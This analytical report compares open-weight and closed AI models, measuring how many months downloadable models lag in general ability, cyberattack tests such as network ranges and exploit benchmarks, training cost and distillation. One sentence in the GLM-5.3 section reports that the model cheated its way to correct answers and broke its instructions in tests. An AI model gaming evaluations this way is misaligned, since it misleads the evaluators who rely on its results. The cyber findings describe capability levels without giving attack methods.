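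The 90% confidence interval for the average ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and it counted as equal only because their scores, 125 and 126, did not differ significantly. A few months later, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

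Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence of this because the first estimate averaged over levels across almost three years, while the second averaged over days across five months. Four months also lies well inside the first estimate's confidence interval.

In May, Epoch took the best open-weight model on a given day and looked back for a closed model it matched. This avoids the problem of unmatched levels, because such a closed model nearly always exists and a lag can be measured for almost any day. But the result depends on which days are counted, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it falls.

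Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore understates how far behind downloadable models usually are, because open-weight models are closest to the frontier on those days.

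### Tests that developers can see

Developers can download many benchmarks, including the questions and answers. Some of that material ends up in their training data, deliberately or not. Developers can also train a model on exercises that closely resemble a popular test without copying its questions. Both raise the model's score more than its ability elsewhere. If open-weight developers do this more than their closed rivals, the measured lag becomes shorter.

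*How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, offers the most direct evidence that open-weight models trail closed models by more on private benchmarks, whose questions are not generally available, than on public ones. It used nine public and eight private benchmarks, and for most of them it set a threshold every five percentage points. It then recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each threshold, which gave about 110 usable pairs of dates. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

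Some important models had not been tested on every benchmark, so someone had to judge whether the first model recorded crossing a threshold was plausibly the first to do so. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the study's human authors overruled some they thought too strict. Older scores on several public benchmarks came from the developers themselves.

Some of the study's errors could make the lag look too long. Benchmarks tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model will cross a threshold early by luck. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the developers never see the questions, but a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI's access to some of the material in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, might have helped its closed models.

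The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ruled out the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on servers it controlled. It first checked that it could reproduce the developer's published score on a science test. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made the model look bad. On these benchmarks, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked about as good as models that were two months old.

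CAISI's scoring method resembles the ECI's, but it uses single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The difference was largest on a public set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. On three public sets of school mathematics problems, both models scored at least 96%. These problems are too easy to tell the two models apart, so the measured gap depends on how hard a test is as well as whether it is public.

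CAISI also compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with frontier models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

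The next table compares four measures of the same two models and lists the closed model that is the nearest match on each measure. The ECI row applies the rule *D* − *T* to Epoch's later edition, without ties.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) | 2 months or less, for coding (Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8) |
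| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| CAISI | About 8 months (GPT-5) | About 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| ECI | 8.5 months (GPT-5) | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The ECI's estimates agree with CAISI's here even though the index includes many public benchmarks, so leaked questions cannot explain all of the disagreement. The choice and weighting of tests must matter too. Two quite different methods put both models six to nine months behind, so the two-month figures are hard to accept as measures of general ability.

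Even private tests may understate how far open-weight models lag. The LessWrong study speculates that the lag is longer in real work, because large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis write that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They credit this preference partly to the better software Anthropic has built around its model.

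### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues also argue that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. Their three eras are early scaling, reasoning models (which began in September 2024), and agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era they chose benchmarks that people cared about at the time, set the best result on each to 100, and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the model that opened the era.

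In the reasoning era the wait was 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. In the agentic era it was 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. Using different benchmarks for each era is sensible, since old tests cannot distinguish between new models and new tests are too hard for old models. But three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the length of the wait depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agentic tests, and Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 is the starting model for the agentic era, the wait fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a third.

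GPT-5 reached Opus 4.5's level on the ECI in August 2025, three and a half months before Opus 4.5 did. Counting from Opus 4.5 therefore leaves out almost half of the wait for that level of general ability, although it may be a fair starting point for work with software tools.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows a falling lag. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was about 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Part of that fall may come from the index used, which consists of tests that are hard for current models. Older models all score low on these tests, so small chance differences can change their order. The index rates DeepSeek-V3 as equal to Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus and was only 3.5 months behind the first closed model to reach its score.

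The LessWrong study found the opposite trend on both public and private benchmarks. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew after that. The release-day lags that Raschka computed for major models show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. There is little evidence of a lasting change in either direction.

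The newest Chinese models may nevertheless have come closer to the frontier than their predecessors. Both the LessWrong study and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 predate Kimi K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that this model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. This briefly put an open-weight model within three points of the top score. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, the model was two months behind the frontier when its weights came out.

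The lag also varies with the task. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index but first in a contest for designing attractive web pages. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In October, it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability.

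Comparisons between countries measure something slightly different, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open-weight. CAISI's May results put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. The later ECI scores put the best Chinese model, open or closed, 5.2 months behind when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came out in May 2026 and 4.4 months behind when Kimi K3 came out in July. China leads among open-weight models. In early December, Raschka found the best American one, Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

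### Release dates and restricted models

All of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model reaches customers, but the model exists before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. By Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, or 21 months after OpenAI finished training it.

Open-weight developers also hold models back for a while. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before it published the weights. A comparison of two developers' skill should correct for both delays. The public's wait for a level that already exists, however, should be measured from when the closed model is ready to when the weights are out. Every estimate based on release dates understates that wait.

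The same is true of restricted models, which the estimates mostly leave out:

| Estimate | Lag | Does it count restricted models? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3.5 months | No |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without ties | No, and it warns that this may understate the distance |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones | No: it defines closed models as those available only through an online service |
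| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | No: it compares publicly released models |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | 3.4 months | No: it treats Claude Fable 5 as the frontier |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months | It tested Mythos Preview, but the lag runs from the public GPT-5.2 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | 4.8–6 months | No: it compares public releases |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | No, and he notes that private models may have reached the scores earlier |

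A restricted model affects the gap whenever it is the strongest model in existence. Outside cybersecurity, the effect was small in CAISI's tests. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, and the best public model, GPT-5.5, scored 78%. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, which put it 38 points behind Mythos Preview and 36 points behind GPT-5.5, a model that anyone could pay to use.

Counting a restricted model changes an open-weight model's lag only if the restricted model reached the same level before any public model did. Mythos Preview makes no difference to the lag of GLM-5.2, because GPT-5.2 had been on sale at that level since December 2025. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which had come out 175 days earlier. If Mythos Preview would have scored about as high as Fable 5, Ergo's lag grows to at least 238 days, counted from Anthropic's announcement of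 Mythos Preview on 7 April, or 280 days, counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version.

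## How soon do freely downloadable models match restricted ones at cyberattack tasks?

In November 2026, a freely downloadable model caught up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos models in simulated attacks on small corporate networks. That was seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and five months after it gave vetted partners the slightly stronger Mythos 5. It is less clear whether freely downloadable models have also caught up at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

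Mythos Preview was withheld mainly because of its hacking skill, so testing open-weight models on cyberattack tasks shows how long it takes the public to get a restricted skill without safeguards. These tests are also fairly easy to score, because an attack on a practice network either reaches its target or doesn't.

### The level that open-weight models had to match

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index called the Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months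 ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Companies in Project Glasswing reported far more serious flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but they also spent far more on looking for them. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. So the public may already have had much of this skill when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

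The level an open-weight model has to match also depends on the version of Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. Those Mythos Preview attempts used an early version of the model. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that the version Glasswing members received completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. An open-weight model that completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts would therefore have matched the early version but not the later one.

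### AISI's estimate of July 2026

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate of the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. People with a technical background but little knowledge of security could usually solve 18 of them, while the eight hardest require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

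The second kind of test used cyber ranges, mainly The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But the new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier in cyber ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

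The evidence that the lag narrowed is moderate at best, because AISI did not publish the 2025 measurements in detail and the 2026 figure rests on two models. Older CAISI tests do show a wide gap for the earlier generation. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, and the best open-weight model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, scored 49.5%. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

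A separate estimate, from Lyptus Research, falls in the middle of AISI's range. Lyptus measured how long the hardest hacking tasks a model can manage would take a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. Because the lag equals the doubling time, the best open model at any date should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model.

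### Why long attacks gave a longer lag than narrow tasks

A model that fails one narrow task can still attempt the others, but on a cyber range, a model that cannot get past one step usually cannot attempt the next. Small differences in reliability therefore compound. If a model gets past each of 32 steps with the same probability *p* and cannot recover from a failure, its chance of finishing is *p*³².

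| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 98% | 52% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

On 32 separate tasks of the same difficulty, these three models would score 98%, 95% and 90% and look almost equally good. Real models can retry a step, so the true effect is smaller than in the table, but in the same direction.

The steps also differ in difficulty. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps of The Last Ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It matched a four-month-old model on the easier steps, but its overall result matched only that of a seven-month-old model.

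AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. It also had far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so it treated the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. Results also depend on the token budget. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex went from handling tasks that take humans 3.1 hours to tasks that take them 10.5 hours.

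### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together before that date. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best US models, which they tested with safeguards switched off.

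They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and awards partial credit for progress towards a complete exploit. The 76% figure for the US models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
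|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Most serious kind of exploit | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3's failure to produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of the 41 flaws is unlikely to be bad luck. If it had a 7% chance of success on each flaw, and the results were independent, it would fail on all of them only about 5% of the time.

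Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. By that very loose standard, open-weight models took no more than four months to reach a level that was new in April. But the two best closed models at the time completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is a better measure of its usual performance than its one success.

A Moonshot model that came close to the frontier on general benchmarks was far behind at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would give a rival few examples of that skill to train on. This explanation is plausible, but the test results alone cannot confirm it, because Moonshot might instead have put less effort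 into hacking tasks.

### GLM-5.3

After a delay, Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, with open weights in August. According to Z.ai's own figures, it matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. If those figures are right, the lag at finding flaws was less than three months, which fits Epoch's conclusion that earlier models were already good at this.

Other tests show that GLM-5.3 also made real progress at exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the model can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two models as close but not equal. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying a rival's open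 release as dangerous, but CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier.

GLM-5.3 also produced working exploits for real software in a controlled experiment. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it did so for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developer had already published fixes for the flaws, but users had not yet received them. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could exploit known flaws, and provides little evidence about whether it could find new ones.

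GLM-5.3 still had difficulty with long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is generous, because a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model broke its instructions in separate tests, so testers need to check how it reached an answer before giving it credit.

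In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch's Cyber-ECI. It was the top open-weight model and scored about as high as the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, well before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's newsletter compared "today's best open-weight model" with earlier closed ones, which suggests the October count. On that count, GLM-5.3 would have been only about four to five months behind when it was released.

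### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The company said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

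Developers of open-weight models have a good reason to try to keep them from learning cyberattack skills, because skilled users can remove the safeguards. If the model never learned a skill, the user has to teach it, which takes suitable data and computing power.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept about five sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. One possible reason is that Moonshot built on an existing model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves and solves tasks. If so, the removal probably affected only that stage, and the new model inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. General skill at programming and planning also helps with attacks, and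 Moonshot could hardly remove that without ruining the product.

### AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it, through an online service, and refused none of the tasks.

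Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with basic protections; 23 steps | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a harder version that the model attacks from outside | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 |
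| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no deliberate weakness | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, or to rule out a considerable difference in reliability between the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate of about 3% to 56%. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses every attempt, and the two models' averages are nearly equal.

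AISI did not test exploit development separately, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Moonshot's figure of 81%. They also cannot show whether Kimi K3's large deficit on ExploitBench has gone. They do show that removing the material did not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro below Mythos 5 on these ranges. This suggests that a developer probably does not need a restricted model's answers about hacking to match it at this kind of attack.

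All three ranges lacked active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that neither of the two Doing Life ranges necessarily shows that a model could break into a well-defended network. These conditions limit what the results show about real attacks, but they affect the comparison between the two models less, because both faced them.

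Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people own hardware that can run it, but any company with enough computing power can now host it and sell access without Moonshot's permission.

### How long was the wait?

AISI said the lag of four to seven months had "broadly held". The exact figure depends on which dates one compares:

| Starting date | End date | Lag |
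|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff begin using an early Mythos Preview, 24 February | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, 4 November | 253 days (8.3 months) |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, 4 November | 211 days (6.9 months) |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to vetted partners, 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, 4 November | 148 days (4.9 months) |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to vetted partners, 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service, 23 October | 136 days (4.5 months) |

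The gap in the last row is the shortest, but on 23 October nobody outside Moonshot could download the model. The gap in the first row is probably too long, because the version that Anthropic's staff used in February was weaker than the one the company announced in April.

Choosing between the two middle rows is harder. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which supports a lag of 148 days. But Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, and AISI has not reported how Mythos Preview performs on the new ranges. If it performs about as well as Mythos 5, it had already reached this level on 7 April, and the lag was 211 days. A fair estimate of the lag on these ranges is therefore five to seven months.

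Open-weight models took at most seven months to match Mythos Preview on network attacks, which is less time than the earlier trends implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the closed frontier's trend, and open-weight models trailed that trend by four to seven months, they should have needed 11 to 14 months. The comparison is loose, because the seven-month lead comes from an index that mostly measures exploits. Still, it is evidence that open-weight models don't necessarily take unusually long to catch up after a restricted model makes an unusually large jump.

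By then, the best closed models had improved. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, the range that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An error in the set-up gave the model a head start, so the result somewhat overstates its ability, but the older GPT-6 Astra also completed the range.

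Open-weight models have not yet reached this higher level. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September, 96 days before AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, one should solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027, a lag of four to sixteen months behind GPT-6 Astra.

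### Biology

Biology, the other main field that Anthropic's filters cover, has no comparable series of measurements. Evaluators can see within hours whether an attack on a practice network worked, but they cannot safely let someone make a dangerous organism to test whether a model would help. They rely instead on written questions and harmless substitutes, such as designing proteins. Anthropic's published scores for protein design compare its own models, and do not show when an open-weight model reached the same level.

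Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails against both biological misuse and hacking. The lag in general ability, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months in May 2026, could be a first guess for the lag in biology. The cyber results are a reason not to rely on it, because in July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general ability but could not produce any exploits of the most serious kind.

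## Why does a given level of ability become cheaper to reach and to run?

Open-weight developers have matched earlier frontier models while spending far less than the companies that reached those levels first. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Later developers can spend less because the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls several-fold every year, perhaps tenfold. The price of using a model at a given level, as measured by common tests, also falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. But the strongest downloadable models are still far too large for most people to run.

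### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which people in the field call compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the cost of reaching a level into two parts: how many operations a dollar buys, and how much performance a developer gets from those operations. A developer who invests *i* dollars gets *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and these produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Together,

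*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Cheaper chips raise *f*ₕ, and better training methods raise *f*ₐ. Both improve over time, with two results:

- **Access effect:** a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford to reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a fixed budget buys a better model each year, so the developers with the largest budgets can go further than before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a given new ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has a much stronger model. The access effect therefore leads to level access, but the performance effect makes frontier access harder.

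If the cost of a level falls by a constant factor *r* each year, a level that costs *C*₀ today will cost

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

after *t* years. A level that costs $1 billion today and gets three times cheaper each year will cost $1 billion / 27, or about $37 million, after three years. The same formula gives the wait for a developer with a smaller budget *B*:

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *B*) / ln *r*.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $1 billion level after three years | Wait until the level costs $100 million |
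|---|---|---|
| 2× | $125 million | 40 months |
| 3× | $37 million | 25 months |
| 10× | $1 million | 12 months |
| 20× | $125,000 | 9 months |

Two older examples fit a pattern of costs falling by a factor of three to four a year. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match its performance for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

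These figures cover only the final training run. A developer also has to pay staff, buy data and run experiments that fail, so $37 million would not be enough to build the model from scratch.

Some improvements stay inside one company for years, and a developer can learn a great deal from a rival's finished AI system. The simplest form of the model leaves out both facts by assuming that everyone benefits equally from each improvement and can use only AI systems they train themselves.

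### Cheaper chips, better algorithms and better data

Chips are the easiest part to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which makes the same number of operations 3.3 times cheaper over three years. The growth is uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. If better methods also cut the operations needed to a third each year, the total cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A level of ability that cost $1 billion to reach would then cost $11 million after three years, instead of $37 million with better methods alone.

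The effect of better algorithms is harder to measure, and so is the contribution of each improvement. An earlier study of language models estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

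Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which is behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about six times less compute than the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues at larger scales, companies with big budgets have gained much more from better algorithms than small developers have. That is a big assumption, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusion extends to 10²³.

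Better data probably explains more of what small developers have gained. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Progress of ten times a year would make the newer model's training about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. Early developers trained on web pages with little filtering, while developers now filter heavily and add text written by other models to teach particular tasks. Ho is not sure that better data accounts for the whole gain, but it does explain why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

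### Distillation

Distillation is the most direct way for a follower to benefit from a leader's spending. In the original technique, a weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal these probabilities, so a rival has to train on the model's written answers instead.

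Distillation can save a lot of compute because the student model learns from good solutions the teacher model has already produced. DistilBERT, an early example with smaller language models, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation makes a level of ability cheaper to reach only after someone has paid in full to reach it first.

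DeepSeek showed the strength and limits of the method when it used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It needed only about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives scores from Epoch AI on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The size listed for R1 is the number of parameters it uses for each token.

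| Model | Parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost less than five points on MATH but 22 on GPQA Diamond. Distillation can therefore give a developer one narrow skill very cheaply, but it saves much less on a model that is good at everything. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broad frontier ability with several times less compute. He doubts this is enough to make up for a tenfold difference in budget.

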